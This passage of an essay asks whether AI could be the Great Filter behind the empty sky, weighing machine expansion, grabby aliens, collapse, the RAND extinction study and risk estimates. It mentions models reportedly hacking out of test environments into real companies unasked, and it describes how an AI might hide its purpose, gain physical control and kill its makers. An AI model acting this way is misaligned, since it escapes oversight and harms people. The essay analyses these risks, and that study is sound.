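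Lewis thinks the silence should lower the share of humanity's total risk that we attribute to AI, but he concedes that AI could still be very dangerous. He imagines that a planet has a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of getting safely through the arrival of superintelligence. AI would defeat nine civilizations out of ten, and humanity could easily be one of the nine, but the sky would still look empty because hardly any civilizations had ever existed. AI would account for at most one of the 101 powers of ten in the Great Filter, or for none if the machines expanded in their makers' place.

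### Why machines might expand

Lewis's argument depends on at least some AIs spreading. The usual reason to expect this is Bostrom's idea, which Bailey also uses, that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. An AI that proves theorems can prove more with more computers, and one that manufactures something can make more with more metal and energy. Even an AI that only has to keep one object safe has a reason to spread, because an asteroid could hit its planet and its star will eventually die.

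Not every goal works this way. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the forum version of Lewis's essay, suggested an AI whose only goal is to stimulate its own reward signal, a failure known as wireheading. Such an AI might need nothing from outside its solar system. An AI whose task ends on a fixed date might stop then. These systems could be common, but even if only one AI in ten had an open-ended goal, Garrett's galaxy would have produced ten million AIs that did.

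An AI might also be too limited to expand. Killing everyone with an engineered virus could take much less ability than building mines, factories and rockets without human help. But *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* points out that the AI would have to stop growing somewhere between its present level and the level at which we could see it. If it survived and kept improving, it would have billions of years to gain the abilities it lacked at first.

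*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect expansion whatever most machines' goals are. Species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into new territory when they could, and those that spread left more descendants. If a thousand independent AI systems shared a planet and one of them sent copies to other stars, its descendants would eventually far outnumber the rest.

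However, selection requires variety. A single AI that controlled its whole planet and made no independent copies could stay at home for as long as its goals stayed the same. Surviving machines would therefore most plausibly leave the galaxy silent if every civilization ended up under a single AI with a reason not to spread.

### Machines that choose to stay at home

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested one such reason in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026. As Ivliev describes the argument, civilizations become too complex for people to steer, so they leave more and more of their strategic decisions to AI. The AI then rejects galactic expansion because it considers prestige and romance poor reasons to expand. This would keep the galaxy empty without anyone having to die.

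Ivliev agrees that a rational AI might have no use for an empire, but he thinks it would still want backups. Let p be the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything in one place, V the value the AI puts on avoiding that loss, and c the cost of sending probes elsewhere. Sending them is worthwhile if:

p × V > c

The probes would take very little energy to launch. A civilization using 10¹⁶ watts, the low end of Ivliev's range for one that commands a planet's energy, could launch one of his 10-kilogram probes every year with about one part in seven billion of its energy. If it valued its survival as highly as everything else it could do with its energy, even a one in a billion chance of disaster would justify the launches, provided the probes worked.

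The formula leaves out the danger that colonies might pose. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson imagines a world government that forbids expansion because distant colonists could escape its control and eventually become more powerful than it. He calls this a disaster of too much coordination and worries about it roughly as much as about disasters of too little, such as war. An AI that ruled its planet could have the same fear, since a copy of itself in another star system might change over time and come back as a rival. For such an AI, c would include that risk, and staying home could be rational.

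Hanson takes the possibility seriously because other disasters may only cause delays. Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. Even if a disaster killed most animals and plants, the survivors would probably keep complex cells and sexual reproduction, so something as capable as humans could evolve again. But a ruler that stayed in power could also stop every later attempt.

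It would have to stay in power for an extremely long time, though. If a ban on expansion had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any million years, only about one in 23,000 such bans would last a billion years. If 100 million bans each had to last that long, with only one expected to fail, each ban's chance of failure would have to be about one in 100 billion per million years. A machine might keep its goals stable for much longer than any human government could, but nobody knows whether it could do so for a billion years, or whether nearly all AIs would adopt the same ban.

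### Machines that stop with their makers

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, has a simpler explanation for the absence of machines, because he thinks the filter is falling birth rates. In his main forecast, fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman and the world's population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, then falls to 10 million by about 2549 and 10,000 by about 3002. Machines take over more and more of the work, but they never become conscious and remain tools. They stop when the last person dies because nobody needs them any more.

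His evidence that machines will not become conscious is that we don't see them colonizing the universe. This assumes that conscious machines would expand and unconscious ones would not. But a machine programmed to mine metal and build copies of itself could do so without having any experiences. Bacteria spread effectively, and few people think they are conscious.

The people would also have plenty of time to give the instruction before they died out. Ivliev guesses that humanity could have a self-sustaining, AI-run industry in space in 50 to 200 years. Even if it took 200, more than three centuries would remain before the population fell to 10 million in Dougan's forecast. A single launch programme begun in that time could continue after its founders died.

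His account of depopulation is just as vulnerable to exceptions. Population decline could explain the silence only if it reached every subgroup of nearly every species. A group of 10,000 people that kept growing by 1 per cent a year would number a million after about 460 years. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling fertility trend, but that record covers a short period in the history of one species.

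### Machines that spread quietly

The absence of giant structures may only show that machines do not build them. Ivliev expects advanced machines to send small probes that hibernate for long periods, use local materials sparingly and rarely communicate. The probes might avoid planets with life and limit how much they copy themselves. They could carry scientific records, genomes or even embryos, so that a disaster at home would not destroy everything the civilization valued.

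This would considerably weaken the third step of the objection. Searches for waste heat would miss such machines, and Ivliev thinks small, inactive probes would be very hard to find even in the Solar System. The Great Filter is about visible expansion, so AI could be the filter after all if it nearly always replaced its makers and then nearly always spread this quietly.

Ivliev draws a different conclusion. He estimates that probes copying themselves slowly, with each successful one producing two or three more, could create between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. If an old civilization had done this nearby, some trace should be in or near the Solar System. We might have missed it, or the probes might be very sparse, but he thinks the simplest explanation for the lack of a known trace is that no such civilization arose close enough to reach us. Tomaswick (2026),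 in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives more weight to the possibility that successful civilizations are keeping quiet.

The more outposts a civilization has, the harder it is to stay unseen. Ivliev assumes that the original civilization could shut down any of them, but an order might take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. If each of a billion probes had a one in a million chance of losing its limit on copying, about a thousand would spread unchecked. Sagan and Newman saw this danger in the 1980s and argued that advanced civilizations might avoid self-copying machines altogether. Ivliev replies that a civilization could still send probes that cannot copy themselves, or allow only a few rounds of copying. Either would be safer, but every expanding civilization would have to take the same care.

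Ivliev's machines are also a poor match for misaligned AI, because they are cautious and want to preserve life and knowledge. An AI that killed its makers for their resources would have less reason to leave most of a star's energy unused, though it might still hide if it feared meeting something stronger.

### Grabby aliens

Fast expansion could explain why astronomers see no machines even if the machines don't try to hide. Hanson and three co-authors developed this idea in their 2021 model of "grabby aliens". By definition, grabby civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until other grabby civilizations displace them. They could consist of living beings or of machines that have replaced their makers.

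The model starts from the puzzle that humanity may have appeared surprisingly early. If life must get through n hard steps to produce a civilization, the chance that it completes them all on a given planet within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Some small stars will burn about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support advanced life, most civilizations should appear long after ours.

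Grabby aliens would solve the puzzle because once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space and see an empty sky. Observers like us must therefore appear early, before that happens.

Hanson and colleagues use the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, the date humans appeared to estimate how often grabby civilizations arise, and the fact that we see none to estimate how fast they expand. On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

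It may seem strange that nearly half the universe could be taken without our noticing, but light from a fast expander arrives only a little before the expander does. Suppose it starts a distance d away, in light-years, and travels at a fraction v of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the warning time in years is:

d × (1/v − 1)

By any given time, its colonists have also occupied a share v³ of the volume its light has reached, so only observers in the remaining 1 − v³ can see it from outside.

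| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning if it starts a billion light-years away | Share of the volume reached by its light that is still unoccupied |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billion years | 88% |
| 75% | 333 million years | 58% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |
| 99.9% | 1 million years | 0.3% |

A civilization expanding at half the speed of light has not yet reached most of the places from which it could be seen, so many observers should be able to see one. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it has already reached nearly all of those places. In the full model, an observer is more likely to see no grabby civilizations than to see one if they expand faster than about 75 per cent of the speed of light.

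For the same reason, we learn less from the fact that nobody has reached us. If grabby aliens had arrived here long ago, humans would probably never have evolved. A commenter on the forum version of Lewis's essay used this to defend AI as the filter, arguing that civilizations might all turn into fast-moving AI and that each young one would still see an empty sky. Others replied that this could not explain why we appeared so late. The galaxy has billions of stars much older than the Sun. If expanding AI were common, it would long ago have taken most of the places where life could evolve, so nearly all civilizations that see empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do.

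Grabby aliens therefore weaken the objection much more for distant galaxies than for our own. They also shrink the filter from Hanson's original 22 powers of ten to about 13 to 15. The model assumes about 100 million stars in an average galaxy, so one grabby civilization per 100,000 to 30 million galaxies means one per 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ stars. A filter of that size is still far too large for expanding AI to be a common outcome in the Milky Way.

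Hanson and colleagues also calculate how rarely quiet civilizations must turn grabby for quiet ones to be common. They assume that a quiet civilization lasts a million years on average. For us to expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 can turn grabby. For us to expect one to be active there now, fewer than about one in ten million can. Garrett's civilizations last at most 200 years, one 5,000th as long, so for one to be transmitting now, the limit drops to about one in 50 billion. An AI that killed its makers and spread visibly would count as grabby, so Garrett's AIs could almost never do that.

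Many astronomers doubt that planets of small stars suit advanced life, which weakens the model. These stars flare, and one side of the planet may always face the star. If only stars like the Sun count, humans look much less early, so there is less need for a deadline. Hanson and colleagues answer that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. They also consider the possibility that grabby aliens change their surroundings only subtly and expand more slowly. Astronomers might then find the borders of the aliens' territories as long circular arcs across the sky.

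### When evidence of two dangers is better news

If misaligned AI usually expands, it cannot also be a strong late filter. Lewis pointed out that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect an expanding AI to end us. It also follows that the more we fear such an AI, the more of the filter we should place in the past. The economist James Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018) that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence of both a late filter and dangerous AI than if it has evidence of only one.

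An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 10 per cent of civilizations face a late filter, another 10 per cent face a misaligned AI that would replace them and expand, and the other 80 per cent face neither. Most civilizations have reliable researchers, who warn of a danger only when it is real. But one civilization in ten has alarmist researchers, who always warn of both dangers. A civilization that hears only one warning is certainly in danger, because alarmists never give just one. A civilization that hears both must have alarmists, so the warnings are no evidence of danger and its risk is still 20 per cent.

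Real researchers' warnings are informative but imperfect. Suppose instead that reliable researchers warn of 90 per cent of real dangers and 5 per cent of unreal ones, while alarmists warn of 90 per cent of dangers whether or not they are real. The table compares a civilization that hears warnings only about a late filter with one that hears warnings about both dangers.

| What the civilization knows about its researchers | Risk after one warning | Risk after both |
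|---|---|---|
| One group studies both dangers, with a 10% chance that it is alarmist | 66% | 27% |
| Separate groups study each, each with a 10% chance of being alarmist | 46% | 63% |
| All of its researchers are reliable | 69% | 82% |

In this example, a second warning is good news only if it gives us reason to doubt the first, which it can do only if the same fault could have produced both. If different people study the two dangers using different methods, the warnings still cannot both be right, but it is more likely that one of them is right.

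The evidence we are likely to get for the two dangers would come from different sources. A fossil on Mars with a separate origin from life on Earth would be evidence for a late filter, while evidence of misaligned AI would come mostly from experiments on computers. A mistake in analyzing the chemistry of a Martian rock would not make an AI system look dangerous. Miller's more hopeful result would fit better if both warnings came from the same general pessimism about technology. His result also requires that the two dangers exclude each other. If a misaligned AI could kill its makers and then stop working, it could be the late filter itself, and evidence for one danger would support the other.

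## How often AI would have to end everything

An AI that killed its makers and then stopped working would leave a silent planet, and so would a war that destroyed both people and machines. Most of the disasters people fear from AI would leave some people or machines behind. AI can explain the Great Silence only if those survivors almost never expand.

### Collapse, extinction and total loss

In a collapse, people survive but lose their industry and much of their knowledge. In an extinction, everybody dies, though capable machines may remain. In a total loss, the people and the machines are both gone. Of the three outcomes, only total loss is certain to be silent.

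A short calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that each time a civilization reaches humanity's stage, it has a chance e of expanding into space and a chance x of ending permanently. Otherwise it collapses, recovers and gets another try. If the odds stay the same, the chance that it eventually expands is:

e / (e + x)

If e and x are both 1 per cent, 98 attempts in 100 end in a temporary collapse, yet the civilization still has an even chance of eventually expanding. Temporary collapses don't appear in the formula because they only delay the outcome. For one civilization in 100 million to escape, as Garrett's figures require, permanent endings would have to be about 100 million times as likely as expansion. The odds might get worse with each attempt, for example if earlier generations had used up the metals and fuels that are easiest to mine.

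*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates a thousand years of collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, ranging from an authoritarian state short of resources to a stable and egalitarian "Golden Age". In most of these futures, the civilization steadily uses up its resources, and in some it also faces a yearly chance of disaster of at most 0.5 per cent. If its resources run out or disaster strikes, it collapses, lies dormant for some decades, and starts again with part of its original resources.

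Each of the ten futures was run 200 times. Seven collapsed in every run, one of them an average of about ten times per run. Even so, the civilizations were active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the future.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that such interruptions help to explain why astronomers have not detected other civilizations, but the effect is small. If every civilization were active only 38 per cent of the time, the number transmitting at any moment would fall by a factor of 2.6. Each would still have centuries of activity in which to launch a probe.

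The simulation can't show how often a collapse is permanent, because it assumes recovery. However many times a civilization has collapsed, it restarts with about the same share of its original resources. The researchers chose that share and most of the other values by judgement, and they left out settlement of other planets. The simulation is more useful for showing what makes recovery easier. In most of the futures that collapsed, the outcome depended mainly on how fast the civilization used its resources and how much it had left to restart with. A civilization that stored knowledge and seeds well in advance would have more to restart with, and so would be more likely to recover.

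### What a war would leave

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could kill every human being. They began with the hypothesis that it could not, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in 2025.

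Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. A nuclear war could still cause a famine affecting more than five billion people, according to research that Blanco and colleagues cite, but that would leave roughly three billion others.

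A war might do more damage to AI than to people. Advanced computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which come from large plants that are easy to find and destroy. The most likely result of a war fought at machine speed is therefore a planet with some people and very little working AI. Garrett's explanation holds only if those people also die or never recover.

AI may also be less likely to start such a war than Garrett fears. In a separate study, RAND researchers examined six ways AI could do so and judged that none was likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to calm a crisis, and nuclear weapons discourage attacks. But this evidence is about human leaders and their current weapons. Another species might have built far larger arsenals or been worse at backing down.

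### What a disease would leave

Vermeer's team considered engineered disease a plausible cause of extinction. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave far more than the few thousand survivors who could eventually restore the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly.

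Suppose three diseases each killed 99 per cent of the people still alive. If escaping one disease made no difference to a person's chance of escaping the next, 8,000 of eight billion people would survive. In practice the same people would tend to escape all three, because a remote island or a sealed shelter can keep out more than one disease. Vermeer sees these isolated groups as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. An attacker would have to find them and kill them some other way.

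A disease that killed everyone would not harm machines, but whether they kept running would depend on how far automation had gone. Today's data centres would stop soon after their operators died, leaving Earth silent. If machines could already run the mines, power stations and factories themselves, industry would keep running without people.

The RAND team found one threat that isolation would not protect people from. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly plastic production, could make the Earth too hot for people to live anywhere. But an AI that secretly produced that much would already control a large chemical industry, which might keep running after people died out.

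### What a failed takeover would leave

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity. It would need extinction as a goal, control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose. It would also need to keep working without people, because some would survive the first attack and the AI would have to pursue them as society collapsed.

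This makes a silent takeover hard. An AI that can work without people may be able to kill everyone, but it would still be there afterward. If it depends on people, it would probably stop working before it had killed them all.

The exception is an attack that kills everyone at once, launched by an AI that cannot survive alone. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave reasons to think this unlikely. AI relied on people to mine metals, build power stations, make chips and lay cables, and Richards and colleagues expected a superintelligence to recognize this and keep people alive. They also described each major step towards a fully automated economy as a chance for people to intervene.

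Their argument assumes the AI would plan sensibly for its own survival. A less capable system might not, nor might one whose goal didn't require it to survive. AI's ability to break into computers has also improved much faster than its ability to run factories. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to. An AI might therefore be able to attack humanity well before it could survive without people. A failed takeover during that period could leave silence, but only if the attack reached everyone.

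Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI in control of the world would have billions of years to kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. This is a good answer to the claim that people are too scattered for an AI to kill them all. But an AI that stayed in control for even a few thousand years would also have time to build its own factories and rockets.

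### Estimates of the risk

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was worried about future systems and called the risk from existing models "low" (ZMINA, 2026, *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%*).

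Other researchers gave similar figures that month. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said 10 per cent "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

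Estimates range much more widely than these figures suggest. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei and 99.99 per cent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, thinks disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton himself has said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

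Surveys show that AI researchers are concerned about AI but share no single dominant fear. In 2023, the median answer from researchers surveyed was a 5 per cent chance of something like human extinction, or 10 per cent on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most. Extinction was not most researchers' main worry, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two results are compatible because someone can think extinction 5 per cent likely and still worry more about harms already happening.

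The estimates also cover different outcomes. Amodei's is for a "catastrophic outcome", while others count the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of control as doom. The safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September that "most people could die", which would still leave many survivors. Even if humans went extinct, the AI systems could keep running.

Despite these differences, the table uses each estimate as the chance of a silent ending. It shows what would happen if each of Garrett's 100 million civilizations faced that risk once.

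| Estimate | Chance of disaster | Civilizations that survive | Powers of ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, 2023 | 5% | 95 million | 0.02 |
| Hubinger's lower limit | 10% | 90 million | 0.05 |
| Top of Amodei's range | 25% | 75 million | 0.12 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | 10,000 | 4 |
| Needed to leave one survivor | 99.999999% | 1 | 8 |

A 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade would be a grave danger for people alive today, but if nine in ten civilizations survived, the galaxy would not be silent. Even Yampolskiy's figure would reduce the number of civilizations by a factor of only 10,000, when the Great Filter requires a factor of 100 million.

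### Many civilizations failing separately

In June 2026 the researcher Gavin Leech described three scenarios in which a civilization ends silently and gave them chances of 20, 5 and 2 per cent, numbers he calls made-up. If the scenarios do not overlap, the total chance of a silent ending is 27 per cent.

If each civilization's fate is independent of the others', the chance that all n of them end silently is 0.27ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. The table also shows the chance of escape each civilization would need to have for there to be a 50% chance that none escapes.

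| Number of civilizations | Chance that all end silently, at 27% each | Chance of escape that gives even odds of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 2% | 21% |
| 10 | 2 in a million | 7% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10⁵⁷ | 0.7% |
| 100 million | effectively zero | 7 in a billion |

If each of 100 million civilizations had a seven in a billion chance of escape, 0.7 of them would escape on average, and there would be about an even chance that none did. Even if we accepted a 5 per cent chance that none escapes, each civilization's chance of escape could still be only about 30 in a billion.

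Leech's figures could therefore explain why one or two neighbouring civilizations had disappeared, but not why all of them had in a galaxy where many arose. This calculation depends, though, on the civilizations failing independently of one another.

### A cause they all share

Failures often aren't independent, though it is easy to assume they are. In 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Someone who had multiplied the generators' small individual chances of failure would have concluded that this was almost impossible.

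Leech's 27 per cent could mean something similar. Suppose there is a 27 per cent chance that some fact about the universe makes every civilization end silently, and a 73 per cent chance that no civilization does. Each civilization still has a 27 per cent chance of ending silently, but the chance that all of them do is now also 27 per cent, whether there are three or 100 million.

Suppose more cautiously that there is a 10 per cent chance of a fatal law of technology, one that destroys every civilization, machines included, before it can expand. If there is no such law, each civilization has Leech's 27 per cent chance of a silent ending. The chance of complete silence among n civilizations is then:

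0.1 + 0.9 × 0.27ⁿ

As n grows, the second term quickly approaches zero while the first stays the same, so the chance of silence stays at or above 10 per cent however many civilizations there are. Hanson's own calculation also assumes independence. In his appendix, he adds up the chances that an expanding civilization began in each small region of space. This requires that what happens in one region does not affect the odds in another, which does not hold if the regions are subject to a shared cause.

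The silence would also be evidence for such a law, but the strength of that evidence depends on biology. The table starts with a 10 per cent chance of a fatal law and assumes that, without one, a galaxy that had produced many civilizations would show signs of expansion. The first column gives someone's estimate, before looking at the sky, of the chance that the galaxy has produced many civilizations. All the numbers are invented.

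| Chance that many civilizations have arisen | Chance of a fatal law, given the silence | Chance that the law explains the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 9% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 99% | 92% | 91% |

The last two columns differ because a fatal law might hold even in a galaxy that was empty for other reasons. Someone who thinks life rarely starts learns almost nothing about technology from the silence, but someone who was as confident as Garrett that civilizations are common should take a fatal law very seriously. The best evidence for such a law would therefore be a finding that life and intelligence arise easily.

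But the silence is equally good evidence for any other shared cause that would produce it. Travel between stars might be impossible, for instance, which would keep civilizations at home without killing anybody. Hanson also considers the possibility that advanced civilizations can make new universes with unlimited resources, but that the process destroys everything nearby before any colonists can leave. If two such causes seemed equally likely before we observed the silence, they remain equally likely afterwards.

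### Why dual use is the leading candidate

AI can be the Great Filter only if it ends civilizations through a shared cause that operates however much they differ. Careless governments, arms races and greedy companies are poor candidates for that cause, because they depend on how a species thinks and organizes itself. Hanson objected to Sagan and Newman that a social explanation would have to hold in almost every case, and his objection applies to all three.

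Alignment failure could be more universal. If nobody anywhere can make a superintelligence safe, every civilization that builds one will lose control of it for the same reason. Some of the risk in estimates like Hubinger's may come from this possibility. But these failures would leave the galaxy full of superintelligent machines, and at least some of them would have reason to expand.

Hanson mentions one more shared cause, an old civilization that sends out probes to destroy any others it finds. He sees no good reason for such probes not to settle the places they visit as well, since settling would give them more probes and leave less for rivals.

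Dual use is the leading candidate because no other AI-based explanation combines two features. First, its shared cause would lie in physics and chemistry, which are the same everywhere. If knowledge that every advanced civilization wants also reveals a cheap way to destroy a civilization, different politics or bodies might not save any of them. Second, the same method could destroy machines too, whereas a failure of alignment would not.

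The recipe would still have to arrive before the first independent colony and work on nearly every kind of planet, against nearly every kind of body and machine. Someone would also have to use it almost every time.

The recipes people have thought of do not meet these conditions. A virus harms only certain hosts and cannot infect a computer. Vermeer's greenhouse gases would trap heat on any planet with an atmosphere, but the amount needed to kill everyone depends on how warm the planet already is and what its inhabitants can tolerate. A species on a cold world might release such gases deliberately to make it more comfortable.

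### What would count against a fatal law

The experiments on filtered training data and software repair weaken the case for a fatal law, since they show that people can sometimes keep a benefit while reducing the danger. But they can't refute it, because a single fatal recipe that defenders failed to deal with would be enough, and it might be in a field that nobody has explored. Even a careful record in chemistry, biology and computing wouldn't rule that out.

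Better evidence would come from showing that the dangerous discoveries arrive late. If finding a universal recipe for ruin takes more advanced AI than running an independent industry in space, a civilization would normally have colonies before it had the recipe. Progress in space industry without any sign of such a recipe would therefore count against the law, though only gradually. Much stronger evidence would be a settlement that could survive the loss of Earth, built after humanity had superintelligence, or a single visibly expanding civilization elsewhere.

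Dead civilizations could provide evidence in the other direction if several very different planets showed signs of industry that had suddenly stopped. Blanco and colleagues point out that some industrial gases would outlast the civilizations that made them. Two gases once used in refrigerators last only about 55 and 140 years in Earth's air, but carbon tetrafluoride lasts about 50,000 years. Space telescopes now under study might be able to detect such gases on planets around other stars.

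Astronomers would probably not find traces of dead civilizations soon, whether or not a fatal law exists. On Garrett's figures, one civilization arises and dies every hundred years. If each left carbon tetrafluoride in its planet's air for 50,000 years, the galaxy would contain about 500 such planets at any time, or one for every 200 million stars. A telescope that examined a few hundred nearby planets would almost certainly see none of them.

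## What our own existence adds to the evidence

Humanity's existence, like the silence, is evidence about where the filter lies. Some philosophers argue that our existence alone makes a late filter much more likely. Others think the argument only shows that one of its assumptions is wrong.

### Why a survivor's record can mislead

Every observer belongs to a species that has survived so far. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets that have it before anyone there can wonder about its origins. Everyone who did wonder would live on one of the remaining planets, and would look back on a history in which life had always survived.

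Bailey's formula for past catastrophes comes from researchers who think survivors systematically underestimate natural dangers. Suppose each generation faces a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcano, and each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of ending all life. On planets where life has survived, only about one generation in 11 has seen an eruption, so the record makes eruptions look 5.5 times rarer than they are.

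Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose the record shows 100 generations and nine eruptions, none of them fatal. That record is nearly 10¹⁷ times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each generation is 9 per cent as if it is 50 per cent. This evidence cancels the anthropic shadow, so the observed rate is a good estimate.

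Thomas's reply works well for the dangers facing one planet. The Great Filter is a harder case because, with enough planets, somebody would survive somewhere however deadly the universe was. So what we can learn from our own survival depends on how we should reason from our own existence.

### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some class, such as all humans. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) explains that self-indication takes into account how many civilizations like ours there are, while self-sampling considers only how typical we are of those that exist.

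A thought experiment from Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie shows how much the rules differ. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and later learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

| | Chance of tails before you learn your room number | Chance of tails afterwards |
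|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 50% | 1% |
| Self-indication | 99% | 50% |

With self-sampling, waking up is no evidence of how many rooms there are, but a low room number is strong evidence that there are few. With self-indication, waking up is strong evidence that there are many rooms, and a low room number exactly cancels that evidence.

### Grace's argument

In March 2010 Katja Grace applied self-indication to the Great Filter in a blog post called *SIA doomsday*. The argument compares two possible worlds. In one, a single planet reaches humanity's stage. In the other, a thousand planets do, but none of their civilizations expands. The sky looks equally empty from all of these planets, but the second world has a thousand times as many civilizations in our position. If the two worlds seemed equally likely at first, self-indication makes the second 1,000 times as likely as the first, so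 the filter is probably ahead of us.

In *Very Bad News*, Hanson illustrated the argument with three possible worlds of three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first, before intelligence in the second and before space colonization in the third. Three of the five planets that reach our stage are in the third world, so its probability rises from one third to three fifths. Hanson said he had now "drastically" increased his estimate of the risk to humanity and was far more eager to improve its refuges.

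With a filter as large as Hanson's, the effect can outweigh almost any starting opinion. Mark Xu's essay *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* gives the example of someone who sees a one in a billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects a late filter of at most one power of ten. If the whole filter is 22 powers of ten, a late filter of 11 powers would allow 10¹¹ civilizations to reach our stage, while a late filter of one power would allow only ten. Self-indication therefore multiplies the odds of the larger late filter by ten billion, which raises a one in a billion chance to about 91 per cent.

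This conflicts with Sandberg and colleagues' view that the silence is weak evidence about our future. They found it quite likely that life hardly ever starts, but the self-indication assumption makes worlds where life is that rare much less probable.

### Olson and Ord's version

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of civilizations that spread between galaxies. Ord had also helped to write "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox". The new model has two main unknowns: q, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand, and v, the speed at which it does so. If P(q) and P(v) describe what someone believes about these before considering their own existence, self-indication changes them to:

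P(q) → P(q)/q and P(v) → P(v)/v³

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that half of all civilizations expand and that one in a hundred does. Dividing each probability by q, the fraction that expands, gives the lower figure 50 times the weight of the higher one. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the probability of the lower figure rises from 50 to 98 per cent. It rises because, when few civilizations expand, many can arise without filling the space in which others like them might appear.

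Slow expansion also leaves room for civilizations like ours to arise. A civilization expanding at nine tenths of the speed of light fills 729 times as much space in a given time as one expanding at one tenth. Someone who at first found those two speeds equally likely should be 99.9 per cent sure of the slower one after taking our existence into account.

Olson and Ord show that if expansion requires getting past several independent obstacles, self-indication makes each of them look harder to pass. If civilizations must survive and then choose to expand, we should become more pessimistic about survival as well as about the choice. This weakens the comforting explanation that q is low only because civilizations decide to stay at home.

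Finding no expanding civilizations can undo the change in our beliefs about their speed, v. If astronomers were certain to have noticed every such civilization whose light had reached us, finding none would undo the change completely. If they would have noticed only a tenth of them, the 99.9 per cent falls to about 88 per cent. Finding none does not undo the change in our beliefs about q. Those would return to where they started only when humanity began to expand, which is too late for the warning to be useful.

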